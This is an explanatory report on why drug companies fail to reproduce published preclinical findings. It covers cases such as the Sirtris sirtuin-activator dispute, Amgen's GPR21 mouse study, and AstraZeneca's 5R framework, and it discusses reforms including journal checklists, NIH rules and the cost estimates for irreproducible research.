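FORE-SCI is the closest non-commercial match for Amgen. Both chose prominent findings that might lead to treatments and gave an overall verdict on each. The difference between FORE-SCI's replication rate of 17% and Amgen's 11% could easily be due to chance. FORE-SCI's scientists worked at universities and had no drug programme to protect, and the Brazilian laboratories didn't know which result would count as a success. Replication rates can therefore be low without a company's standards or motives, though this doesn't confirm Amgen's figure.

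## Cases in which companies published their refutations

Amgen never named the 53 papers it checked, but drug companies have occasionally named a finding they couldn't confirm and published their experiments. The most expensive dispute was about sirtuins, a family of enzymes that some scientists believed could slow ageing.

### Sirtuins and the fluorescent dye

Sirtuins remove chemical tags called acetyl groups from other proteins, which can change how they behave. In 2003 David Sinclair of Harvard University and his colleagues reported that resveratrol, a compound in red wine, sped up a yeast sirtuin and SIRT1, the version in mammals. Yeast cells treated with resveratrol lived up to 60% longer, according to Scientific American's *Thinning the Fog around Sirtuins*.

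Sinclair co-founded Sirtris Pharmaceuticals to develop drugs that activate sirtuins. In 2007 he and the company's scientists reported that three new compounds were 1,000 times as potent as resveratrol. One made obese mice and rats more sensitive to insulin, which suggested a treatment for type 2 diabetes (Buchen, 2010, *Health benefits of red-wine chemical unclear*). The following April, GlaxoSmithKline (2008) announced that it would buy Sirtris for about $720 million.

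The evidence that these compounds activated SIRT1 came from a test that used a fluorescent dye. In the version used for resveratrol, it works roughly like this:

1. Chemists make a short piece of protein (a peptide) that carries an acetyl group, and attach a dye beside it.
2. They add SIRT1, which removes acetyl groups.
3. A second enzyme cuts the dye loose from the peptides that have lost their acetyl group, and the loose dye glows.
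4. The chemists repeat the test with the compound present. If the mixture glows more brightly, they conclude that the compound has activated SIRT1.

In 2005, one group found that resveratrol made SIRT1 about eight times as active in a commercial version of this test. The effect disappeared when researchers used peptides without the dye. The extra light was an accurate reading, because SIRT1 did work faster on the tagged peptide. But cells don't contain the dye, so the result might have nothing to do with what resveratrol does in a living animal.

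Amgen scientists reported much the same about resveratrol in 2009. Pfizer then tested the Sirtris compounds as well and published the results in *SRT1720, SRT2183, SRT1460, and Resveratrol Are Not Direct Activators of SIRT1* (Pacholec, Bleasdale and colleagues, 2010). The Pfizer team confirmed that all four compounds sped up the enzyme when the peptide carried a dye, but none did so with an untagged peptide or with two complete proteins that SIRT1 normally acts on. Using three physical methods of detecting binding, the team also found that the compounds attached directly to the tagged peptides, which suggested that the dye had created the effect by giving the compounds something to bind to.

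The Pfizer team also tried to repeat the animal result. SRT1720, the compound it tested, didn't lower blood glucose in mice on a high-fat diet. A few of the mice died, although they received the same dose as in the original study. Kay Ahn, who led the work, told Buchen that she didn't want to draw a big conclusion from the mice because every animal experiment is a little different.

Pfizer had made its own supply of the compounds and hadn't published the data needed to judge their purity, so Sinclair argued that the mice might have died because they received something different from what Sirtris had used. This was a fair objection to the mouse experiment, but it was less convincing against the enzyme tests, since Pfizer's compounds had reproduced the original result whenever the dye was present.

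The other defence was that test-tube experiments leave out too much. Leonard Guarente, a sirtuin researcher and adviser to Sirtris, pointed to signs that SIRT1 became more active in cells and animals given the compounds. But a different group found that two of the compounds reduced the acetyl groups on the protein p53 even in cells without SIRT1, so a change that looks like SIRT1 activation can have another cause.

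### The 2013 reply

Sinclair's group and Sirtris eventually produced a much better answer. The dyes in the original tests were bulky and water-repelling, as are some of the amino acids in proteins. In *Evidence for a Common Mechanism of SIRT1 Regulation by Allosteric Activators*, Hubbard, Gomes and colleagues (2013) tested whether the dye had been mimicking one of these amino acids. They measured by-products of the SIRT1 reaction, so they didn't need a dye.

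They found that the compounds did speed up SIRT1 on peptides copied from two natural proteins, PGC-1α and FOXO3a, which both have water-repelling amino acids in the right places. Replacing those amino acids weakened or eliminated the effect. They then found more than 400 candidate sequences with a similar pattern in other natural proteins, tested five, and saw the compounds work on three.

The compounds mainly made it easier for SIRT1 to act on a peptide that was scarce. A standard equation for enzymes shows what this means:

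rate = V × S / (K + S)

Here V is the enzyme's top speed, S is the concentration of the peptide, and K is the concentration at which the enzyme works at half its top speed. Suppose a compound cuts K to a tenth of its original value. If S was a tenth of the original K, the enzyme speeds up from 9% of its top speed to 50%. If S was ten times the original K, it speeds up only from 91% to 99%. So whether a compound seems to activate an enzyme can depend on how much of the peptide the researchers use, as well as on which peptide.

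The strongest evidence in the reply came from a mutant enzyme. Changing one amino acid in SIRT1 left its normal activity intact but weakened its response to 117 activating compounds. The researchers put either the normal or the mutant enzyme into mouse muscle cells that had none of their own. The compounds increased the cells' mitochondria, which supply their energy, only in cells with the normal enzyme. This addresses the main weakness of the earlier cell experiments, because a compound acting through some other protein should have worked equally well with either enzyme.

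Pfizer and Sirtris therefore both seem to have been right about their own measurements. The dye was necessary in the original test, as Pfizer said, and Sirtris has good evidence that some natural proteins can do what the dye did. Scientific American notes that the protein sequence that both Sinclair and his early critics used happened to lack the necessary amino acids. But activation of SIRT1 on certain proteins is a narrower claim than the one GlaxoSmithKline paid for.

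Some independent support came from *A Molecular Mechanism for Direct Sirtuin Activation by Resveratrol*, which describes the structure of a related enzyme, Sirt5, bound to resveratrol and a dye-tagged peptide. The dye occupied a pocket where part of a natural protein would normally sit. The 2013 reply was far from independent, since 14 of its 30 authors worked for Sirtris or its parent company and Sinclair was an inventor on patents that Sirtris had licensed. Pfizer and Amgen also had a commercial interest, as competitors of GlaxoSmithKline. Still, both sides had published enough detail for other scientists to test their explanations.

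A few days after the reply appeared, and nearly five years after buying Sirtris, GlaxoSmithKline said it was closing the Sirtris site, which still had 60 employees. It called the research "highly successful" and said the work needed the resources of its larger laboratories, according to Xconomy's *GlaxoSmithKline Shuts Down Sirtris, Five Years After $720M Buyout* (2013). It said it had started no new clinical programmes because it was still developing tools to establish that its compounds acted directly on SIRT1, which the critics had questioned in 2005.

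The trials that did go ahead were mostly disappointing. GlaxoSmithKline stopped testing a form of resveratrol in patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, because it might do little good and could contribute to kidney problems, as Xconomy's *Glaxo Ends Resveratrol Drug Study* reported. In a 28-day trial of the compound SRT2104, people with type 2 diabetes tolerated it well but their glucose control didn't improve, according to the review *Lysine Acetylation as a Regulatory Mechanism in Cardiometabolic Disease*. Researchers interrupted a trial of another compound, SRT3025, after it affected the heart's electrical rhythm, according to *Human Sirtuin Regulators*. These results count against the drugs as treatments but don't settle how the drugs affect SIRT1.

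GlaxoSmithKline could have learned about the dye problem before it bought Sirtris, because the 2005 results were public. Those results concerned resveratrol rather than the new compounds, and the company may have decided that the results in diabetic animals mattered more. Even so, a test with an untagged peptide would have cost little compared with the $720 million purchase price. A large commercial stake gives a company a reason to check a finding, but it doesn't guarantee that it will run the right test or act on an unwelcome result.

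Scientists still disagree about the original claim. *Emerging roles of SIRT1 activator, SRT2104, in disease treatment* states that the early Sirtris compounds "effectively activate SIRT1", while *SIRT1 in Neurodegenerative Diseases* calls resveratrol's status as a direct activator controversial. Publishing a refutation gave other researchers results they could use, but the original claim still appears in the literature.

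### STK33 and cancers with mutant KRAS

Amgen's dispute over the enzyme STK33 was closer to the routine work of choosing a cancer target. Many tumours depend on a mutated form of the gene *KRAS*, and for decades chemists struggled to make drugs that act on its protein. An alternative was to find another protein that only these tumours need. In 2009 Scholl and colleagues reported in *Cell* that STK33 was one. When they used RNA interference to silence its gene, cancer cells that depended on mutant *KRAS* died, while other cancer cells survived.

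Amgen's scientists, led by Carol Babij, published a refutation in *Cancer Research* in 2011. They silenced *STK33* in *KRAS*-dependent cells and saw no effect on survival. Silencing *KRAS* itself did reduce survival, so the method could detect a gene that the cells needed. The team had also screened successfully for compounds that block STK33, but these didn't selectively kill the cells either, consistent with Amgen's other evidence that the target was useless.

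Two of the original researchers, Stefan Fröhling and Claudia Scholl, contested Amgen's conclusion in a letter to the journal. In 2012, however, they co-wrote a study in *PNAS* of a new STK33 inhibitor, which also failed to kill *KRAS*-dependent cells. This doesn't entirely rule out the 2009 result, because silencing a gene removes the whole protein, whereas an inhibitor blocks only its activity as an enzyme, and the protein might have some other function. Even if it does, a company still couldn't kill these cells with a drug that blocks only the enzyme activity.

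By the time Amgen published, it had little left to protect. A company that believes in a target has a reason to keep its data from competitors, but it has much less reason once it gives up on the target. The remaining deterrents are the work of writing the paper and the risk of an argument with the original authors.

### Amgen's three papers of 2016

In February 2016 Amgen tried to make this kind of publication easier. Alexander Kamb, its head of research, and Bruce Alberts, a former editor of *Science*, launched a channel for replications on F1000Research, an online journal that publishes papers before reviewers assess them. Companies and universities could submit both successful and failed replications. F1000Research's *Preclinical Reproducibility and Robustness* requires full methods and data from contributors and signed, public reports from reviewers, and it lets the original authors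 respond publicly.

The channel's first three papers came from Amgen, and all reported failures to confirm earlier work. One was about GPR21, a receptor protein whose gene had looked like a promising target for diabetes and obesity. In 2012, two groups had reported that mice lacking the gene handled glucose and responded to insulin better than normal mice. *GPR21 KO mice demonstrate no resistance to high fat diet induced obesity* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2016) describes how Amgen came to doubt these findings.

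Both groups had used mice from the same company, Deltagen. The gene for GPR21 lies within an intron of a longer gene, *Rabgap1*. An intron is a stretch of DNA that cells copy but then cut out when they make the gene's messenger RNA. To disable *Gpr21*, Deltagen had deleted part of it and inserted about 5,300 letters of other DNA. Amgen's scientists suspected that the insertion had also damaged *Rabgap1*.

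They measured the activity of thousands of genes in tissue that one of the 2012 groups had collected. Only *Rabgap1* had changed in all four tissues they tested. A more specific test in liver and brown fat found normal amounts of the part of its messenger RNA that comes before *Gpr21*, but far less of the part that comes after it, as one would expect if cells often stopped copying *Rabgap1* when they reached the inserted DNA.

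The scientists then made new mice with a much smaller change, a deletion of 29 letters inside *Gpr21* itself:

| | Deltagen's mice | Amgen's new mice |
|---|---|---|
| Change to *Gpr21* | Part deleted, about 5,300 letters inserted | 29 letters deleted |
| *Rabgap1* message | Later part greatly reduced | Normal |
| Glucose tolerance on a high-fat diet | Better than in normal mice | Same as in normal mice |

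The scientists compared 17 of the new mice with 17 normal littermates, all male. When the mice were 11 weeks old and still on ordinary food, the scientists made them fast for four hours, gave them a dose of glucose and tracked their blood glucose for an hour. They then switched the mice to a high-fat diet and repeated the test after 4 and 15 weeks. They found no difference between the two groups in weight, insulin or glucose tolerance at any of the three ages.

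With 17 mice per group, the experiment had about 80% power to detect an effect of one standard deviation, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. The scientists also acknowledged that they didn't measure the GPR21 protein. And they didn't show that *Rabgap1* was responsible for the original result, which would have required mice with damage to that gene alone. They concluded only that it may have contributed.

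A direct replication might never have found this problem. Any laboratory that ordered the Deltagen mice could have repeated the 2012 experiments exactly and got the same encouraging result, because the mice really were healthier. The two groups had in effect already replicated each other. Shared materials like these may also help explain why Bayer found that results on a target were no more likely to be reproducible when more groups had published on it.

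Another of the three papers, on the enzyme USP14, cast doubt on a proposed way to help cells clear the proteins that build up in diseases such as Alzheimer's. The third was about bexarotene, a cancer drug. In 2012 Gary Landreth and colleagues had reported that it lowered amyloid-beta, a protein that accumulates in the brains of Alzheimer's patients, in mice engineered to develop similar deposits. Amgen couldn't confirm the effect.

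Landreth replied, in a comment published with Alzforum's *Truth Will Out*, that Amgen hadn't repeated his experiment. It had used ordinary rats instead of the engineered mice, and it had dissolved the bexarotene. His team had used the clinical version, a fine powder suspended in water, which he said the body handles differently. He cited a published summary of six earlier attempts to repeat this part of his work. By his account, those that used the powder had succeeded and those that used the dissolved drug had failed.

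Landreth had an obvious interest in defending his result, but the differences he listed are substantial. Amgen's experiment is reasonable evidence that the effect doesn't appear in every animal and with every form of the drug, but poor evidence that the 2012 result was wrong. Landreth could at least answer Amgen in public, unlike the cancer researchers whose papers went unnamed.

### Who gains from publishing a failure

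Alberts and Kamb argued in *Publishing confirming and non-confirming data* (2016) that unreliable findings force companies to spend a lot of money checking them. In F1000's *Industry and academic leaders collaborate to launch new publishing platform* (2016), Kamb added that companies waste resources repeating work that others have already tried privately.

He was probably right about the waste. Suppose five companies each spend $1 million checking the same false finding. If the first to finish had published before the others began, it would have saved them $4 million in total. But it would have saved nothing itself, and its four competitors would have had more money to spend on better targets. A company gains from publishing only if other companies publish too, and it can't be sure that they will. According to Alzforum, Kamb was trying to persuade other companies to contribute.

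Academics also struggle to publish refutations. Lawrence Rajendran of the University of Zurich spent two years revising a paper that challenged a prominent Alzheimer's finding before *Nature* rejected it. Alberts told Alzforum that scientists are also reluctant to alienate powerful people in their field. A channel that publishes within days removes the delay but doesn't make scientists less reluctant to submit, and earlier outlets for negative results had attracted few papers.

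### Antibody makers that submitted to open testing

Pfizer and Amgen published doubts about other people's claims. Publishing doubts about its own products is harder for a company, but some antibody manufacturers have helped others publish doubts about theirs. An antibody that attaches to the wrong protein can spoil every experiment that relies on it.

YCharOS, an open-science project based at McGill University in Montreal, tests antibodies that manufacturers donate. Its scientists try each antibody on ordinary cells and on cells that lack the gene for the target protein. A good antibody produces a signal in the ordinary cells and none in the others. If the signal is the same in both, the antibody is detecting something else.

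In 2023 the project reported in *eLife* that it had tested 614 commercial antibodies against 65 proteins. More than half failed at least one test. Scientists had already used hundreds of the poorly performing antibodies in published research. The manufacturers reassessed more than half of these, and withdrew many of them or changed their recommended uses.

The antibody manufacturers had reasons to cooperate. A manufacturer with thousands of antibodies in its catalogue loses little by withdrawing one, and it gains independent evidence for those that pass. Sirtris had much more to lose, because its whole value depended on the claim that its compounds activated SIRT1. The manufacturers had also let others do the testing, so they couldn't quietly drop the results they disliked.

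This didn't correct the papers in which scientists had used the faulty antibodies. A manufacturer can change its catalogue in a day, but only authors and journals can correct a paper, and they would first have to work out whether the faulty antibody had affected its conclusions.

### Why the published cases may be unusual

Companies may find out what went wrong less often than the sirtuin and GPR21 papers suggest. A failure with a clear explanation, such as a dye or a damaged neighbouring gene, makes a better paper than an unexplained null result.

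Suppose companies fail to confirm 60 findings and learn why in 10 cases. If they publish five of those cases and one of the other 50, readers will see six papers, five of which explain the failure. They might conclude that companies can explain 83% of their failures, when the real figure is 17%.

Readers also can't calculate a replication rate from the published cases, because nobody outside the companies knows how many findings they checked. Kamb said that Amgen devoted huge resources to reproducing published studies and in many cases couldn't reproduce them. The company released three of those attempts in 2016. Alberts told Times Higher Education that drug companies had generally not made such work public (*Amgen launches new platform to help fix scientific ‘reproducibility crisis’*, 2016).

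Successful checks are probably even harder to find, since companies prefer to keep sound targets to themselves. The scientists who most want to know whether a finding is sound, including the university team that made it, may have to wait until the company files a patent or starts a trial.

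## What changed afterwards in company pipelines and in published research

Much of a drug company's response to unreliable research happens in private. The company can check findings more carefully, drop weak targets sooner or look for better kinds of evidence, and if this works, more of its drugs should succeed in trials. Other readers of the same papers benefit only if the company publishes what it learned, or if journals, universities and funders change how scientists work. Since 2012, some companies have reported large improvements in their success rates. The measured improvements in published research are smaller, and mostly concern how well papers describe experiments rather than whether the results can be reproduced.

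### AstraZeneca's five rules

Between 2005 and 2010, AstraZeneca, a British-Swedish drug company, brought 4% of its candidate molecules through phase 3. The industry average was 6%, according to Endpoints News' *AstraZeneca’s outgoing R&D chief Mene Pangalos reflects on a 14-year R&D turnaround*. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) adds that AstraZeneca moved more compounds into late trials than its competitors, but a larger share of them failed there. The main reasons were poor safety, weak target validation, no proof that the drug had reached its target, and a failure to pick the right patients.

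The company's scientists reviewed their small-molecule projects from those years and published their conclusions in *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014). They settled on five things that a project had to get right, known as the 5R framework. AstraZeneca (2021) defines them in a company brochure, roughly as follows:

- Right target: the target has a strong link to the disease.
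- Right tissue: the drug reaches the intended tissue and has the right effect there.
- Right safety: scientists have tested safety as far as possible in human-like systems before trials begin.
- Right patient: the company knows which patients are likely to benefit most.
- Right commercial potential: the drug offers something that enough patients need.

The target rule most directly addresses the problem that Bayer and Amgen described. A project team has to show a strong link to a disease with more evidence than a single exciting paper, ideally from patients. The tissue rule also helps a company judge its targets. If a drug fails and nobody measured whether it reached the target, the company can't tell whether the target was wrong or the dose was too low.

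AstraZeneca's work on MTH1, an enzyme that clears away damaged building blocks of DNA, is a good example of a careful target check. In 2014, two papers in *Nature* reported that blocking MTH1 with a drug kills cancer cells. AstraZeneca's chemists made three unrelated families of compounds that blocked the enzyme, and confirmed that they did so inside cells. None of them had the expected effect on cancer cells. A chemical flaw could explain one family's failure, but is unlikely to explain all three. Kettle and colleagues published the results in 2016, in *Potent and selective inhibitors of MTH1 probe its role in cancer cell survival*, so other companies could learn from them.

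For 2012–2016, AstraZeneca reported that 19% of its candidates had successfully completed phase 3, nearly five times the earlier rate. Endpoints News reports that the industry average fell to 4% over the same period.

### Was it the rules?

Companies usually do better after a run of bad luck, whatever they change. That alone would have raised AstraZeneca's success rate by only two points, to the industry average of about 6%, rather than to the 19% it reached. Good luck could still have inflated the later figure, since a few extra successes make a large difference to a rate this low.

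It is harder to say which of the changes helped. A candidate has to pass four stages to complete phase 3: the remaining laboratory and animal tests, then the three phases of trials. The overall success rate is the product of the four:

overall rate = laboratory × phase 1 × phase 2 × phase 3

If a company raises its success rate at each of four stages by half, the overall rate rises about fivefold (1.5⁴). AstraZeneca could therefore have reached 19% through moderate improvements in several areas, with better target evidence responsible for only some of them. *Six decades of evidence*, a contribution to a debate about animal testing, makes a similar objection. AstraZeneca changed its target validation, dosing models, choice of patients and safety tests together, so nobody can isolate the effect of any one change. The move to precision medicine, which matches drugs to particular groups of patients,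 was a major change in itself. The company says 90% of its pipeline now takes this approach, compared with 10% in 2009.

BioCentury gave AstraZeneca credit for publishing its figures, but pointed out that they covered well-established targets and conventional types of drug. If a drug that acts on a protein already helps patients, the protein almost certainly matters in the disease. For example, AstraZeneca's lung cancer drug osimertinib acts on mutated forms of EGFR, a protein that the company's older drug gefitinib also blocks. Osimertinib was an advance because it works against a mutation that makes tumours resistant to gefitinib, but EGFR was already an established target.

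A shift towards safer targets can raise a company's overall success rate even if the company gets no better at choosing among new ones. Suppose candidates with new targets succeed 2% of the time and those with established targets 22% of the time. A company with established targets for 10% of its candidates would have an overall success rate of 4%, and one with 85% would have a rate of 19%. A shift that extreme probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, but a smaller one could explain part of it. BioCentury thought the more telling test would be whether the rules helped with novel biology.

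A higher success rate doesn't necessarily mean more drugs. A company that takes 100 candidates forward at 4% and one that takes 21 forward at 19% both end up with about four. The second company spends much less, but it may have reached 19% partly by dropping difficult ideas that would have worked. Like Bayer's and Amgen's checks, the rules are better at catching false findings than at recovering good ideas that people have wrongly given up on.

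AstraZeneca also calculated the rates itself, and the counting method can change the result a lot. *Trends in clinical success rates and therapeutic focus* describes a method, often used in the industry, that counts only drugs that leave a phase during the chosen years. Suppose 100 drugs enter phase 2, and by the end of the period 20 have moved on, 30 have failed and 50 are still in phase 2. This method gives a success rate of 40%, although the final figure could be anywhere from 20% to 70%.

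### Later figures from outside the company

AstraZeneca was still quoting the rise from 4% to 19% in its 2021 brochure. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025) provide a more independent check in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, although one of them worked at Novartis, a competitor. They counted the active ingredients that 18 large companies tested in people between 2006 and 2022, and the new drugs that the FDA approved from those companies in that period. AstraZeneca had 17 approvals from 129 ingredients, or 13.2%.

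The average of the 18 companies' rates was 14.3%. Pooling all the drugs gives a rate of 274 out of 2,092, or 13.1%, almost the same as AstraZeneca's. These figures neither confirm nor contradict the company's claim that it improved. A company that went from below average to well above it could easily look average over the whole period, and many drugs that entered trials in the later years hadn't had time to reach approval by 2022.

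Pfizer has reported an even larger improvement than AstraZeneca, with its success rate rising tenfold over about a decade to 21% in 2020. Its rate in the 2006–2022 figures is 11.5%. Schuhmacher and colleagues describe its approach as looking for early signs that a drug is working in patients, then dropping the weaker candidates. Since the two companies reported such large gains with different methods, AstraZeneca's target rule may not have been essential.

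Amgen, which had checked 53 landmark papers, ranks first with an approval rate of 22.8%, but the same table lists 13 approvals from 95 active ingredients, which is 13.7%. The higher figure would be right only if Amgen had tested 57 ingredients. Bayer's approval rate was 17.1%, but with 14 approvals from 82 ingredients, the difference from the average could easily be chance.

Even an accurate ranking would be a poor measure of how well these companies check academic findings, because in many cases someone else had chosen and validated the drug's target. Schuhmacher and colleagues note that large companies obtained 65% of their newly approved drugs from outside between 2015 and 2021, mainly from biotechnology firms.

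Better target evidence hasn't eliminated failures at AstraZeneca. Medicines Discovery Catapult's *Target discovery at AstraZeneca* reports that lack of efficacy was still a root cause of failure after the company adopted the rules, and that this problem led it to invest in finding better targets.

### Evidence from human genetics

One way to find better targets is to rely less on cells and mice and more on human genetics. People inherit slightly different versions of the gene for a protein such as Q. If people with a less active version get a disease less often, a drug that blocks the protein might help prevent or treat the disease. Because people inherit their versions more or less at random, this evidence has some of the strengths of a randomized experiment.

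Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, tested whether such targets do better in trials. They matched a database of drug programmes to published genetic findings, and looked at pairs consisting of a target and a disease. They counted a pair as supported if genetic studies had linked the target's gene to that disease or a very similar trait. Then they calculated

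relative success = success rate of supported pairs / success rate of unsupported pairs

where success means going from phase 1 to approval. The result was 2.6. In cancer, where many of the important mutations arise in the tumour instead of being inherited, evidence from tumour mutations gave a ratio of about 2.3.

If unsupported pairs succeed 10% of the time, supported ones would succeed 26% of the time. A company that raised the supported share of its pipeline from 5% to 30% would then raise its overall success rate from 10.8% to 14.8%. That increase would be worth a great deal of money, but it is far less than fivefold. Even a complete switch from unsupported to supported targets would multiply the success rate in trials by only 2.6.

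This comparison is observational, and companies may work harder on targets with genetic support or persist with them for longer. Geneticists might also study genes more closely once successful drugs have made them famous, which would make genetic support look more predictive than it was when companies chose the targets. Minikel and colleagues found that the ratio hardly depended on the year of the genetic discovery, which counts somewhat against the second explanation.

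Genetic evidence has also covered few projects so far, only about one in twenty of the pairs in active development. It lets a company avoid depending on a doubtful mouse experiment, but it doesn't show anyone else which mouse experiments were wrong.

### Success rates across the industry

If most companies had learned to choose better targets, the improvement should be visible in phase 2. The main estimates for large groups of companies follow, the first from the Knowledge Portal on Innovation and Access to Medicines and the rest from Schuhmacher and colleagues.

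| Companies and years | Drugs that advanced from phase 2 | Phase 1 to approval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 large companies, 1991–2000 | 40% | 11% |
| 835 companies, mostly biotechnology firms, 2003–2011 | 32% | 10.4% |
| 1,779 companies, 2011–2020 | 28.9% | 7.9% |
| 14 large companies, 2018–2022 | not given | 10.8% |
| 18 large companies, 2006–2022 | not given | 14.3% |

Phase 2 success seems to have fallen, but the first row covers only large companies, while the next two include hundreds of small ones, which may take more risks. The 14.3% in the last row doesn't show a recovery either, because that study counts a drug as a success after its first approval for any disease, whereas some of the others count each disease separately.

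*The endless frontier?*, a study of drug projects up to the 2010s, reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It reports that failure rates fell at every stage of development, although the fall in phase 3 wasn't statistically significant, and that companies were giving up on failing projects sooner. It suggests better validation of targets, including genetic validation, as a possible cause, but didn't test this. Better patient selection is another possible cause.

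Some people measure productivity by cost instead. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* repeats a well-known estimate that the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending has halved about every nine years since 1950. Unreliable papers can't be the main cause of such a long decline unless the literature has been becoming steadily less reliable for decades, which none of the replication projects has shown.

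The industry figures could reflect a modest improvement or none at all. The best evidence that companies make better decisions is still the genetic data and a few companies' claims about themselves.

### Checklists and funders' rules

Journals and funders started to change their rules at about the same time as AstraZeneca. In May 2013, the *Nature* journals began to require a methods checklist for life science papers. Researchers had to state, for example, whether they had randomized their animals, blinded the people measuring the results, calculated the sample size in advance and explained which data they had left out.

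In *Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research improve reporting?* (2019), the NPQIP Collaborative compared papers from before and after the change. Before it, none of the animal-research papers they examined in the *Nature* journals reported on all four of these points. Afterwards, about 16% did. In a matched set of papers from other journals, the figure stayed below 1%, so a general improvement in the field can't explain the difference. But about five in six of the later *Nature* papers still fell short, even though these journals employ professional editors.

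A checklist that nobody enforces seems to do much less. The ARRIVE guidelines, first published in 2010, list what a report of an animal experiment should contain. In *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance with the ARRIVE guidelines* (2019), Hair, Macleod and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 1,700 animal-study manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE* either to the normal process or to one that also required authors to complete an ARRIVE checklist.

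No published paper in either group complied fully. When the researchers divided the guidelines into 38 smaller items, they found a clear improvement in only one, the reporting of how the animals were kept, which rose from 52% of papers to 74%. Those details are useful, but less important than randomization or blinding. This is stronger evidence than the *Nature* comparison because the checklist was randomly assigned. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since the *Nature* editors could delay a paper until its authors supplied the missing information.

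A checklist completed at submission also comes too late to change how an experiment was done, so an author who didn't blind one can only disclose that. Rules for grant applications apply before the experiments are done. Since 2016, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, has asked most applicants to assess the strength of the earlier work they are building on and explain how they will make their own experiments rigorous. They must also say how they will authenticate important materials such as cell lines, and how they will take account of sex.

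The effect of the last requirement is the easiest to measure. *A 10-year follow-up study of sex inclusion in the biological sciences* (Woitowich, Beery and Woodruff, 2020) found that the share of studies using both sexes rose from 28% in 2009 to 49% in 2019. But in most of the fields it examined, researchers were no more likely to analyse their results by sex. The comparison had no control group, so NIH's rule may have caused only part of the increase.

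These studies all measure what scientists report, and better reporting doesn't guarantee that more results are true. Nobody has repeated comparable samples of cancer experiments from before and after the reforms. A team would need to repeat about 170 experiments from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the replication rate from 40% to 55%. At the cancer project's price of about $30,500 per completed experiment, that would cost more than $10 million. The project repeated experiments from papers published from 2010 to 2012, before most of these rules existed, so its results can serve only as a baseline. In 2021, when the project ended, Rodgers and Collings thought journals had encouraged more complete reporting but still had work to do, especially on making data and code openly available.

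### What happens to a paper after a failed replication

One sign of science correcting itself is that researchers cite a paper less after others fail to replicate it. The best data on this come from psychology, because many psychologists published their replications at the same time. *Is psychological science self-correcting?* (von Hippel, 2022) followed 98 articles from 2008 whose replications were published in 2015. A failed replication reduced citations by only 5–9% compared with a successful one, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited an original study also cited its replication.

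Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, found that only 12% of later citations to papers with failed replications acknowledged the failure. Scientists sometimes cite a paper to criticize it, so a steady number of citations can hide a change of opinion, but the low percentage suggests this was uncommon. The cited papers came from psychology, economics and general science journals, and cancer biologists may behave differently, particularly if their own experiments depend on a result. Even so, if psychologists mostly overlooked replications that received worldwide publicity, one failed experiment in a specialist journal is unlikely to change a field by itself.

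### Replication becomes federal policy

In 2025 the US government made replication a political issue. At his confirmation hearing in March, Jay Bhattacharya, who became director of NIH, named replicable research as one of his priorities. He wanted the agency to fund replications and help scientists publish them. In May, President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, directing federal agencies to rely on research that is reproducible, transparent and open about errors and uncertainty, and to treat negative results as useful.

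The case for publicly funding replications is strong, since academics and companies both gain little from publishing them. NIH already pays for much of the research in question, and 0.1% of its roughly $48 billion annual budget would cover nearly 1,600 experiments at the cancer project's cost per experiment, compared with the 50 the project completed.

Many scientists nevertheless opposed the order, mainly because of how agencies would enforce it, and thousands signed an open letter against it. The order lets agency heads assign a political appointee to handle alleged violations, including by correcting scientific information. Critics feared that officials could cite reproducibility to dismiss inconvenient research on subjects such as vaccines or pollution. The Center for Open Science, which had helped to run the cancer project, shared many of the order's stated aims but was also concerned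 about political control.

The results of the cancer project make this fear more reasonable. The project's success rate for positive effects ranged from 3% to 79%, depending on the test. An official who could choose the test after seeing the result could reject or keep almost any finding. Registered Reports prevent this by fixing the analysis in advance, so a federal programme that used them would be much harder to manipulate.

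The administration also proposed to cut NIH's 2026 budget by about 40%. Smaller grants would encourage laboratories to run smaller experiments, and small experiments are one reason results fail to replicate. Supporters of replication could argue, however, that fewer, more reliable studies would be a better use of the money.

### Where the $28 billion comes from

Advocates of reform often say that irreproducible preclinical research costs the United States $28 billion a year. The figure comes from Freedman, Cockburn and Simcoe (2015), in *The Economics of Reproducibility in Preclinical Research*. Freedman ran a non-profit organization that promotes standards for biological research, and the other two were economists at Boston University. Their calculation has two steps:

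1. Americans spent about $114.8 billion a year on life science research. About 49% of it, or $56.4 billion, went on preclinical work.
2. If half of that work is irreproducible, its cost is 0.5 × $56.4 billion = $28.2 billion.

The spending figure is reasonably solid, but the 50% is much less certain. Freedman and his colleagues combined published estimates of how often studies have faults in their design, materials, laboratory procedures or data analysis. The same study may have several of these faults, and nobody knows how often that happens, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 18% to 88.5%. They chose 50% as a round number slightly below the midpoint.

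| Assumed irreproducible share | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| 18% | $10.2 billion |
| 50% | $28.2 billion |
| 88.5% | $49.9 billion |

The calculation also applies the same rate to all preclinical spending, whoever paid for it. Bayer and Amgen had tested published findings, which came largely from academic laboratories, so their reports provide little evidence about the reliability of companies' own unpublished work. Government sources provided roughly $38 billion of the $56.4 billion. Applying the 50% assumption only to that government-funded work gives a cost of about $19 billion.

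Not all of this money is wasted. A replication can fail because the original effect was real but smaller than reported, and an experiment that turns out to be wrong may still produce a useful method or train a student. Preventing the failures would also cost money, for larger groups of animals and better materials. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out what other scientists and companies spend building on false findings, which could exceed the cost of the original experiments. The $28 billion figure is therefore a reasonable illustration of how large the problem might be, but a poor estimate of how much reform would save.

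### Should universities give refunds?

Michael Rosenblatt, then chief medical officer of the American drug company Merck, thought universities had too little to lose from irreproducible findings. In *An incentive-based approach for improving data reproducibility* (2016), he proposed that when a company funds a collaboration because of a university's findings, the university should refund some or all of the money if those findings turn out not to be reproducible. This would give the university a reason to check its scientists' work before offering it to a company.

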